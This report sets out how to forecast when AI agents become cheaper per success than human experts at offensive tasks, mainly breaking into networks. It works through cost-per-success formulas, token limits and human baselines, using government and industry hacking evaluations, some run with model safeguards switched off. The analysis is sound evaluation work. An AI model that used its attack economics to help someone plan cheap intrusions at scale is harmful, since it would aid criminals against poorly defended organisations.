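# Forecasting When AI Becomes Cheaper per Success Than Human Experts at Offensive Tasks

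## What the cost crossover means

The cost crossover is the date when an AI system becomes cheaper than a qualified person at completing a given task, counting the cost of all its failed attempts. The idea applies to any kind of work, but it matters most for offensive tasks, which are tasks that help an attacker. The main example is breaking into computer networks, and others include fraud, mass persuasion and some steps in the misuse of biology. Skilled labour in these fields is expensive, which has long limited how many attacks people attempt and against whom.

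### Agents, tokens and retries

The systems in question are AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a goal in ordinary language and works towards it over many steps, using tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and adapts as results come in, "with little to no human oversight". In a hacking task, a step is often a single command. The agent issues it, reads the target computer's response and picks the next one. An attempt is one such run, ending in success, failure or a spending limit.

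Developers charge for an agent's work by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Re-reading text the model has already processed and stored costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which matters because an agent re-reads its history at every step. An attempt would cost $20 if the agent read 1 million new tokens ($8), re-read 20 million ($4) and wrote 200,000 ($8). Actual costs are of the same order. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task. The average attempt cost around $10, and none reached $60.

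At such prices, a failed attempt costs the buyer a little money and nothing else. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a security company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts, at $1 per attempt. An attacker who keeps trying will spend about $100 on average for each success, which a great many criminals can afford. A 1% success rate sounds like incapacity because people are used to human exams, where a candidate who fails 99 times out of 100 plainly lacks the skill.

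That $100 is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If the attempts are alike and independent, it is also the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The calculation assumes that the hundredth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that makes the same mistake every time will not succeed by trying again, and neither will one whose target has locked it out.

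*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares the lowest cost per success of any model on a given problem with the cost of hiring an expert, and calls the lower of the two the frontier. The crossover is the date when the AI becomes cheaper than the expert. If an expert needs three hours at $100 an hour, the human cost is $300. The agent at $100 per success then has a cost ratio of one third, so the crossover has already happened. If each attempt cost $5, the same agent would cost $500 per success, and the expert would still be cheaper.

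In this framework, old models remain available, so new ones can lower the cost frontier for a fixed problem but never raise it. A crossover on such a problem should therefore be permanent. In practice, a crossover can reverse for attackers, because defenders repair the flaws that made a target easy and providers can raise prices or withdraw a model.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

When somebody announces that AI "can now" carry out some kind of attack, they may have any of four events in mind.

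The earliest milestone is usually the first success at any price, when a model completes the task once, regardless of cost. Until then, the cost per success has no finite value, and the useful figure is how much the testers spent before they gave up. Irregular, for example, contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the testers abandoned after $2.

The crossover is the point at which an AI agent's cost per success equals a human expert's. An agent that fails 99 times in 100 can still reach it if each attempt is cheap enough.

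Cost parity at the reliability the user needs is a stricter test, and how strict depends on the user. A 1% success rate is enough for a gang that probes thousands of companies. But an intelligence service that expects its target to notice after three tries would have only about a 3% chance of success at that rate, and spending more on tokens would not improve that. The service needs to know when an agent that succeeds in, say, nine out of ten attempts will cost less than a person who does the same.

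Widespread use, meaning adoption by many attackers, can begin before the cost crossover. A novice who could never have hired an expert may use an agent even if it costs more per success than an expert would.

The dates can also nearly coincide, as results from AISI's cyber ranges show. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing multi-step attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. By December it had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two later OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, so first success and high reliability arrived together. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew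 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median of $168 and 15.4 hours.

An expert paid $100 an hour would have to break into Zero Energy in about an hour and forty minutes to match that $168 price, so cost parity probably came in the same few weeks. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and an error in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also statistically compatible with a true success rate of only about 78%. The $168 covers only model usage, and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* points out that cost per success leaves out the cost of building the agent, fitting it to a particular target and any human supervision.

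Evidence of how widely attackers use AI is separate from evidence of what it costs them. On 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the surge in newly found software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

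### What a forecast must state

Nobody can score a forecast such as "AI will be cheaper than human hackers by 2027" until its author specifies the task, the target's defences, the criterion for success, which AI models count, the wages of the human experts, and whether those experts may use AI themselves.

A forecast needs to specify the task first because results vary widely between tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require finding new flaws in real software and hardware: 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium, 39% on hard and 0% in the top tier. A forecast about "hacking" could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which tier was used. The model also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a difficulty grade is a poor substitute for naming the exact test.

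Defences matter just as much. In an earlier comparison of models, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. AISI hardened Zero Energy considerably, but no defenders worked against the agents there either. A crossover on an unguarded network applies to other unguarded networks, which are common, but it doesn't carry over to a bank with a security team on shift.

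Success may also mean only finding a flaw, or it may require the agent to exploit the flaw, move through the network and extract the data. The success criterion should include the token budget, which limits how much text an agent may process in one attempt. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, agents solved about 8% of the tasks they had failed at the lower limit. Forecasters who agree on everything except the budget can therefore reach different crossover dates.

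Forecasters should say which models count, because prices vary widely. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for a range test of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These prices are per attempt, so a lower price doesn't guarantee a lower cost per success, but GLM-5.2 did reach a level similar to Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Forecasters should also say whether they mean a model as the public can buy it or one with its safeguards off, as in the Zero Energy runs.

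Erol and colleagues estimate the human cost by multiplying an expert's time by a market rate and assuming that the expert nearly always gets the answer right. That assumption is fair for exam questions that experts wrote, but not for intrusions, where skilled people also fail. The market rate also depends on whether the expert is a salaried tester in London or a freelancer on a criminal forum.

Forecasters easily forget to specify whether the human experts may use AI, which can change what the comparison means. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* draws its evidence from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In RAND's research with human participants, novices and technical users alike found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. People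 with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cost of a success has therefore fallen sharply for people who may use AI, as well as for AI working alone. Since such a person can hand the entire job to the agent, the agent working alone can never be cheaper by more than the value of that person's time. The cost comparison then has little point, but it is still worth forecasting how much human labour a successful attack needs.

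A forecast that meets all six conditions might be that by 1 July 2027, a model on public sale will copy a marked file from a named test network at a lower cost per success than five professional penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack their own systems). The model would have its normal safeguards and use at most 50 million tokens per attempt, while the testers would work without AI and be paid UK contract rates. The network's live defenders would end an attempt at the first confirmed alert. People with very different views about AI could still agree on whether this had happened.

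### Why cost matters for offence

A profit-seeking attacker goes after a target when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. For sophisticated attacks, most of that cost has been skilled labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats this labour as a bottleneck and warns of far more attacks if AI can replace it.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains how AI agents could end what Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". Expert intrusions require rare skills and a lot of time, so the few people who have the skills can work on only a few targets at once, and they choose valuable ones. A software company with 50 employees has therefore faced little risk of a targeted, expert attack, however poor its defences. Large enterprises have benefited too, since they could plan around a limited number of serious attempts. If agents make the expert part of the work cheap, the number of serious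 attempts will no longer depend on the number of experts. Suppose an intruder could expect to extract $2,000 from a firm. Nobody would spend $10,000 of expert time on attacking it, but at $100 per success it becomes worth attacking, as does every other firm of its size.

The argument holds even if agents can't run a whole operation, because a human team that gets its slowest step done cheaply can already take on more targets. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an earlier assessment by Irregular, found that models still got lost in large, open-ended networks and relied on people for direction. Two models have since solved Zero Energy without human help, which weakens Irregular's earlier reservation about full autonomy.

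CNAS (2025), an American think tank, doubts that cheap AI will help defenders as much as attackers. If the best models stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them across everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate the same spending on one weak spot. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes two advantages for defenders: they have considerably more money in total, and developers can search their software for flaws before releasing it. The balance probably varies by target, and small organisations that are slow to update their software seem worst placed.

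The attacker-scarcity argument is weakest where failure is punished. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts at $1 each costs $100 per success. If every failure also cost the attacker $50, perhaps in stolen passwords that no longer work, the 99 failures behind an average success would add $4,950, raising the total to $5,050. An attempt that defenders detect can also expose the technique behind it, as the Golden Gate Institute explains. If an attacker reveals a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not know about, it may stop working against every target, not just the one attacked, once the makers fix it. Criminals also fear prosecution, and states fear retaliation. Irregular accepts that for a skilled group with one well-guarded target, a high chance of success within a few attempts can matter more than cost.

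Attackers also face limits other than the cost of hacking. Thieves still have to launder the money, so cheaper break-ins do little for a gang that is short of launderers. One expert on the Golden Gate Institute's panel observed that state attackers generally lack intelligence about their targets rather than technical ability, so cheaper hacking would help them little. Lower costs matter most for attackers with many possible targets and little to lose from a failed attempt, especially those who previously could neither do the work nor pay someone else to do it.

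## Calculating an AI agent's cost per success

An agent's cost per success follows from its measured average cost per attempt, C, and its success rate, p. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and let X be the average cost of one success. The attacker pays C for the first attempt. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the attacker faces the same average cost X again. So X = C + (1 − p)X, which simplifies to X = C/p. Erol and colleagues call this the cost-of-pass and derive it more directly from the fact that a success takes 1/p independent attempts on average, each costing C.

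The actual cost of a success varies a lot around this average. In the earlier example of a 1% success rate at $1 per attempt, about 37% of attackers would still not have succeeded after spending the average $100. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success has to budget about $300. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this variance. It matters little to a gang that attacks hundreds of companies, because its costs average out, but it matters a lot to someone with $100 and one target.

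### From test runs to a cost

Erol and colleagues turn the formula into a five-step procedure. The tester runs a model several times on each problem, with the same prompt and settings, and records how often it succeeds. The tester then calculates the average cost of an attempt by multiplying the tokens used by their price and adding any charges for outside tools. Dividing this cost by the success rate gives the model's cost-of-pass on that problem. Next, the tester finds the frontier for each problem, which is the cheapest option among the models and the human expert. Finally, the tester averages the frontier costs over all the problems in the set.

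The order of the last two steps makes a large difference. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, cost about $0.25 per attempt on a set of graduate-level science questions and answered 74% of them correctly. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives about $0.34 per correct answer. Erol and colleagues get $8.07 because o1 failed some questions on all eight tries, and they assign each of those questions to an expert at $58. If the expert had to answer about 13% of the questions, that would account for nearly all of the $8.07. Halving o1's token price would barely change the total.

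Taking the cheapest option also avoids assuming that the newest model is the best value. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but that its average cost per success was similar or slightly higher.

Token prices are a poor guide to C. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, compares three Anthropic models. Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices but the highest cost per success, at $93.30, compared with $18.90 for Opus 5 and $11.20 for Fable 5.1. Sonnet succeeded in 24% of its attempts, compared with 75% for Fable, and typically took four times as many turns.

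The program around the model, often called a scaffold, can affect the cost just as much. It passes commands and results between the model and the computer and controls how much of the history the model receives. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with several scaffolds on the same ten tasks in finding software flaws. With one scaffold, the model solved all ten for a total of $8.58, or 86 cents per success. With another, it solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. A forecaster who used only the second figure would overestimate what an attacker has to pay per success by a factor of more than eleven, because the attacker can choose the cheaper scaffold.

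### Irregular's two examples

In December 2025, Irregular proposed the same measure for security tests under the name "expected cost per success" and illustrated it with two of its own challenges. One involved the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. The other required the agent to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
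|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic flaw | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Movement through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The network challenge has the higher success rate but costs four times as much per success, partly because Irregular limited runs to 100 steps on the cryptographic challenge and 1,000 on the network challenge.

Successful runs cost less than average because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing agent tends to continue until it hits the limit. In the network challenge, the average failed run must have cost about $41.60. There were 23 failures for every success, so failures account for about $958 of the $965 cost per success. That total is 135 times the $7.15 cost of a successful run alone.

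Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most critical flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic cautioned that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost per success is nearly $20,000 if only the critical flaw counts, or a few hundred dollars if all the findings do.

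On FrontierCyber, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successful runs were substantially cheaper at equal token prices. Cost per success also includes the cost of failed runs, which this price comparison leaves out. Cost per success has probably fallen too, since the newer model fails less often.

### Choosing the spending limit

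Failed runs tend to use all the tokens they are allowed, so the token limit affects both C and p. AISI and Irregular studied this by giving models much higher limits than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, at a twenty-fifth of the extra cost.

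As a result, cost per success first drops and then climbs as the token limit rises. If the limit is very low, the agent runs out of tokens before it can finish anything. Raising it very high mostly adds spending on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their difficult challenges, and they recommend finding the limit where cost per success is lowest.

A rough calculation shows how the dip in cost per success arises. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with a limit of 50 million. Suppose that tokens cost $0.20 per million, which fits AISI's average of about $10 a run at the higher limit, and that every run uses its full allowance. Each success then costs $8 at the lower limit and $33 at the higher one. If the success rate rises exactly in line with the logarithm of the token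 limit, the cost per success is lowest, at about $7.35, with a limit of just under 3 million tokens. Cutting the limit to 1.2 million would raise the cost to about $23.

On these numbers, repeated runs at the cheapest limit appear to be better value than long runs. The price of one 50-million-token run would buy 17 runs at the cheapest limit. If those runs were independent, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, against 30% for the long run. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that with independent tries, the chance that they all fail shrinks by the same factor for every dollar spent. A single long run gets worse value as it goes on, because the agent has to process an ever longer history and its costs grow faster than its number of steps.

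But the argument depends on short runs having some chance of success. Agents solved some of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose above 10 million tokens, and an agent that needs 20 million tokens for a task will not complete it in 3 million, however often it tries. A forecaster should find the limit with the lowest cost per success separately for each task, since an average over many tasks will favour the short runs that suit the easy ones.

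The extra successes gained by raising the spending limit also cost more than the average success. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of the 39 challenges in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, succeeded in 76.1% of runs with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10, while the total cost rose from $30.43 to $48.88. By the definition used here, the cost per success rose from about $0.34 to $0.48, and the 12 additional successes cost about $1.53 each. The published costs per success, $1.03 and $1.45, are three times higher, apparently because the paper divides the total cost of all three rounds by the number of successes in an average round.

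A larger token budget does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that substantially raising an unnamed model's token limit brought almost no improvement, even though the model had hit its limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks. AISI found that newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones, but it cautions that this pattern may not extend beyond hacking.

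### When the agent never succeeds

A series of failures can show that success is rare, but not that it is impossible. Suppose an agent fails 100 times in a row at $5 per attempt. If its true success rate were 3%, a streak that long would occur slightly less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. At the same confidence level, a success costs at least about $167 on average.

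The bound is a third of the $500 that the testers spent in this example. This ratio holds for any long series of failures, because the 95% limit on p is about three divided by the number of attempts. So if testers spend $10,000 on repeated attempts without a success, the cost per success is at least about $3,300.

Small samples can make a weak model look incapable. With eight tries per question, as in the tests by Erol and colleagues, a model with a true success rate of 5% has about a two-in-three chance of failing all eight. The bound also applies only to the set-up tested. An agent with no successes at 10 million tokens may have several at 50 million, or with a better scaffold.

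An estimate based on one or two successes is nearly as uncertain. Irregular does not say how many runs produced its 4.16% success rate, but one success in 24 would give that rate. If that was the sample, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the $965 cost per success could be anything from $190 to $38,000. A forecaster who fits a trend through such points needs to account for that range.

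### Averages over mixed tasks

If an agent attempts two tasks equally often at $10 per attempt, and succeeds 90% of the time on one and never on the other, its pooled success rate is 45% and its pooled cost per success is about $22. That figure is wrong for both tasks. A success on the first task costs about $11, and the agent can't succeed on the second at any cost.

Pooling success rates across problems misleads most when an agent can retry. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small language model with an average success rate of 27% per try on competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might hope, since the two tended to fail on the same problems.

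The pooled figure is useful for an attacker who has a long list of targets, can't tell in advance which are easy, and tries each of them once. In the two-task example, that attacker will pay $22 per success. An attacker who needs to get into one particular company can't use that figure, because the agent may always fail there. A forecast about opportunistic crime can therefore pool its tasks if their mix resembles the real targets, but a forecast about espionage needs a cost for each task.

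Published averages can also leave out failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the safety document that accompanied the model, gives Irregular's average costs per success as $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for evading detection. These averages cover only the challenges the model solved. They are useful for pricing those challenges, but a model could lower its average by failing the expensive ones every time.

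Refusals can also make a model's cost per success misleadingly low. In the comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solve of any model, at $0.42 on their published basis, but it succeeded in only 9.4% of runs. It refused 106 of the 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing, so the low figure applies only to the few challenges it agreed to attempt. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, the same model succeeded in 87.2% of runs, though other conditions may also have changed between the two tests.

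### Paying to check the results

C/p assumes that a success can be recognized without further work. This is true of capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent either has the hidden text or doesn't, and of exploits that open a locked system, because gaining access shows that the exploit worked. But when an agent reports a flaw in a piece of software, someone has to check whether the report is true.

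Erol and colleagues show that the formula can give a misleadingly low cost when a model guesses. They told a small model to pick answers at random on the multiple-choice science questions, and its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for o1. A quarter of its answers were right, but they were unusable without a way to tell which ones. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding models that guess this way, or adding the cost of checking to the cost of each attempt.

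If the agent claims success in a share *a* of its attempts and each claim costs V to check, the cost per success is (C + aV)/p. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) provides realistic rates. Heelan, a security researcher, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on code from the Linux operating system that contained a flaw he already knew about. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and produced 28 false reports. At an assumed $1 per run, each success would cost $12.50 before checking. If an expert needed an hour at $100 to check each of the 36 reports, the cost per success would be about $460, nearly all of it for human labour. Cheaper tokens would hardly reduce that cost, but a model that made fewer false reports, or could test its own claims, would.

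More attempts can't make up for an unreliable checker. Suppose an agent has a success rate of 5%, and the checker accepts every correct result along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the checker will on average accept 5 correct results and 4.75 wrong ones, so an accepted result is correct only 51% of the time. Paying for more attempts doesn't change that share. Iyengar derives the general form of this ceiling, which is the share of correct results among all the results the checker accepts.

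If acting on a wrong result does harm, it may be best to stop retrying early. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write code until it passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with more thorough ones. They scored each correct program as a gain and each faulty one as a loss. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, because problems that take many tries are usually the hard ones, where a program that passes the basic tests is more likely to be faulty. When the loss was larger than the gain, the best number for some weak models was zero. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any agent whose user can't tell good output from bad.

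### When failure costs more than tokens

If each attempt costs C in computing and succeeds with probability p, there are (1 − p)/p failures per success on average. Let L be the average additional cost of a failure, such as the loss of a stolen password. The cost per success is then (C + (1 − p)L)/p. With C at $10 and p at 5%, a success costs $200 when L is zero. When L is $500, the 19 failures per success add $9,500, bringing the total to $9,700.

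When failures are expensive, a reliable agent can cost far less per success than one with a low price per attempt. Suppose one agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while another costs $100 and succeeds half the time. Both cost $200 per success if the loss per failure, L, is zero. If L is $500, the first costs $9,700 per success and the second $700. A forecaster who assumes that failures are free may therefore misidentify the cheapest model, as well as the date when AI becomes cheaper than human experts.

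The meaning of L depends on the attacker. A criminal who loses access to one company and moves on to the next pays only to find a replacement, which may cost almost nothing. An attacker who needs a specific target can't replace it at any price. If each failure carries a one-in-five chance of losing that target for good, an agent with a 5% success rate per attempt will get in only about 21% of the time, even with unlimited money for tokens. No value of L makes the formula work in that case, so the forecast should estimate the probability of success instead.

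Forecasters cannot estimate L from test environments without defenders, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to cancel the AI's advantage. Suppose a human expert costs $3,000 per attempt, succeeds 80% of the time and suffers the same loss from a failure. With L at zero, the expert costs $3,750 per success and the $10 agent costs $200. Each dollar of L adds $19 to the agent's cost per success and only 25 cents to the expert's. The two costs are equal when L is about $189, so the crossover has happened only if a failed attempt costs this attacker less than that.

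## Setting the human cost to compare against

A person's cost per success has the same form as an agent's. It is the average hours per attempt, times the hourly cost, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If a professional spends 20 hours on an average attempt at $100 an hour and succeeds half the time, each success costs $4,000. Data on people is hard to get because a tester has to pay a professional for every hour of every attempt, while an agent can run a hundred times overnight.

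The closer the two costs are, the more precisely the forecaster needs to know the human cost. If the AI costs a hundredth as much as the human expert, the estimate of the human cost can be off by a factor of ten without changing which is cheaper. When the costs are nearly equal, a twofold error shifts the crossover date by the time it takes the AI's cost to halve.

### How baselines go wrong

Most published human baselines record time rather than cost, because researchers built them to grade task difficulty. One of the best documented comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For their main set of tasks, they kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and used only those times to set the length of each task.

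Leaving out the failures makes human work look cheaper than it is, since the failed hours are paid too. Suppose 40% of professionals complete a task in 8 hours and the rest give up after 5. There are 1.5 failures for every success, so a success takes 15.5 hours of paid work, almost twice the recorded 8. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

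However, dividing by the measured success rate can overcorrect. METR's pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. An intruder who earns nothing without a result would probably persist longer. In the example, 8 and 15.5 hours are reasonable lower and upper bounds on the labour per success.

METR's choice of average also lowers the figure. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean because it better predicts AI models' performance. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 9, the geometric mean is 3 hours, but an employer who hires both pays for an average of 5.

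Competition records have a different problem, because the winner of a large field is much faster than a typical expert. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to hacking and took the human times for Cybench from "first blood" records, which show when the first team solved each challenge. If solving times follow a log-normal distribution in which two-thirds of competitors take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median, the fastest of 100 will need about a twelfth of the median time. Elapsed time can also understate the labour involved when people work in teams. A challenge solved after 7.5 hours may have taken a team of four up to 30 hours of labour.

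For most other tasks, Peters had no human times and estimated them with the help of an AI model. Peters, a software engineer, relied more on the model for longer and harder tasks. The comparison between AI and humans therefore depended partly on an AI's guesses about human speed, especially for the tasks with the highest human cost.

Erol and colleagues didn't time anyone either. They took experts' hours and pay from the records of how each question set was made where they could, and otherwise from sources such as contest rules and tutoring rates. Professional penetration testers are much less consistent than the near-perfect experts in that framework. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professionals who examined the same environment found between 3 and 13 valid flaws each. At equal pay, the cost per flaw would differ more than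 fourfold between the best and the worst. Most flaws were found by only one or two people, so a client who needed a particular flaw found would usually have had to hire several.

The baseline also depends on what the person already knows. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI models' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. Most attackers start out like the contractors because they have never seen the target's network, whereas a disgruntled employee is closer to a maintainer.

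Hours and pay must therefore come from people of the same skill level. On one challenge in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took 3 hours on average and experts about 37 minutes. Multiplying the beginners' hours by an expert's rate would overstate the cost of using an expert almost fivefold.

### Two baselines for hacking

AISI, the British institute behind the cyber ranges, also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, each with an estimated human time. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for those six. One unusually fast or slow expert could therefore change the baseline considerably for the long tasks, where a person costs most.

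Lyptus Research, a non-profit that Peters helped to form, set out to replace the AI-assisted estimates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes its 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals calibrated. Lyptus paid its participants and, according to its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, matched tasks to their skills. This clearly improves on a software engineer's guesses. But ten people are unlikely to have timed each of the 291 tasks several times, so the data probably show little about how much experts differ on any one task. Because of the matching, the times are also those of suitable specialists, whom an attacker would first have to find.

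Neither baseline covers operations that take a skilled team weeks. METR has the same difficulty with software, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster can add up the times of a longer operation's stages, but the total will leave out the time people spend choosing between routes and recovering from dead ends.

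Biology has a reporting standard that would suit cybersecurity too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, how they performed and how their conditions differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why and to justify what they compare the model with instead. A cost forecast also needs the hours people spent on failed attempts.

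### Four measures of human cost

Published hourly rates vary widely. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) prices security experts at $45 an hour and calls this conservative. METR uses $150 an hour for AI researchers, equivalent to a $300,000 salary for 2,000 hours a year.

The choice of hourly rate doesn't always change whether models or experts are cheaper. In *Cybersecurity AI*, experts needed 30 to 90 minutes to map the possible attack routes in an exercise. At $45 an hour, that cost $22.50 to $67.50, and the language models did it 62 to 450 times more cheaply. At $150 an hour, the models' advantage would be about 200 to 1,500 times.

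When AI and human costs per success are close, the way human cost is measured can determine which is cheaper. The table below prices a task that takes 20 hours per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each success requires 40 paid hours on average. The prices are illustrative assumptions, not survey figures.

| Measure | Assumed price | Human cost per success | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
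| Salary | $75 an hour | $3,000 | An agency or gang with permanent staff |
| Contractor rate | $150 an hour | $6,000 | A buyer who needs a specialist once |
| Market price of the result | $5,000 per result | $5,000 | A buyer who can purchase the flaw or the access |
| Low-wage pay | $20 an hour | $800 | An attacker who recruits where skilled labour is cheap |

An agent that costs $2,000 per success would be cheaper than people on the first three measures and two and a half times as expensive on the last.

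A salary is the right measure for organisations that already employ attackers, but the hourly figure should include equipment, management and idle time. If staff spend only half their paid hours on attacks, each attacking hour costs twice the nominal wage. Contractors build such costs into their rates, which is one reason they charge more. A legitimate contractor's rate may still underestimate the cost of hiring someone to commit a crime, because a person who risks prison will usually want extra pay.

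The market price of a result already includes the cost of failure, so a forecaster shouldn't divide it by a success rate. For example, a company that offers a bug bounty usually pays only the first outsider to report a flaw in its products, and everyone else who searched gets nothing. But a bounty reflects how much the company values the report as well as the labour behind it. For an attacker, the price on a criminal market is a better guide, provided the attacker can buy there. That price will fall if sellers start to use AI, so a forecaster needs to record its date.

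The crossover should come latest for attackers who can recruit where pay is low, because an agent's tokens cost roughly the same everywhere but skilled labour doesn't. The forecaster still needs success rates and hours for those workers, since someone who earns a fifth as much per hour but takes five times as long is no cheaper.

### When nobody is for hire

All the hourly measures assume that the attacker can find someone to do the work. This is often false because skilled attackers are scarce, as Irregular describes, and most people with the rarest skills have legal, well-paid jobs. A small-time criminal doesn't know them and can't offer them anything they would accept, so he couldn't hire them at a rate of $150 an hour.

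For such an attacker, a forecast should compare the AI's cost with the value of the attack. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $20,000 from breaking into a company. The work would cost $4,000 at an expert's normal rate, but no expert will take the job. An agent becomes worth using once it costs less than $20,000 per success, well before its cost falls to $4,000. A forecast based on wages would therefore give too late a date for the people with the least access to experts.

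Scarcity matters less for an intelligence service with its own trained staff, but wages can understate its costs too. If its best people already work at full capacity, putting them on one target takes them off another, and the true cost is the value of the operation the service gives up.

### The human baseline moves

Human experts also use AI, so the cost of expert work can fall while wages stay the same. Suppose a professional working alone always completes a task in 20 hours at $150 an hour, for a total of $3,000. With an agent, the same person needs 2 hours and $50 of tokens, for a total of $350. If the agent alone costs $400 per success, it costs less than a seventh as much as the unaided professional but $50 more than the professional with an agent.

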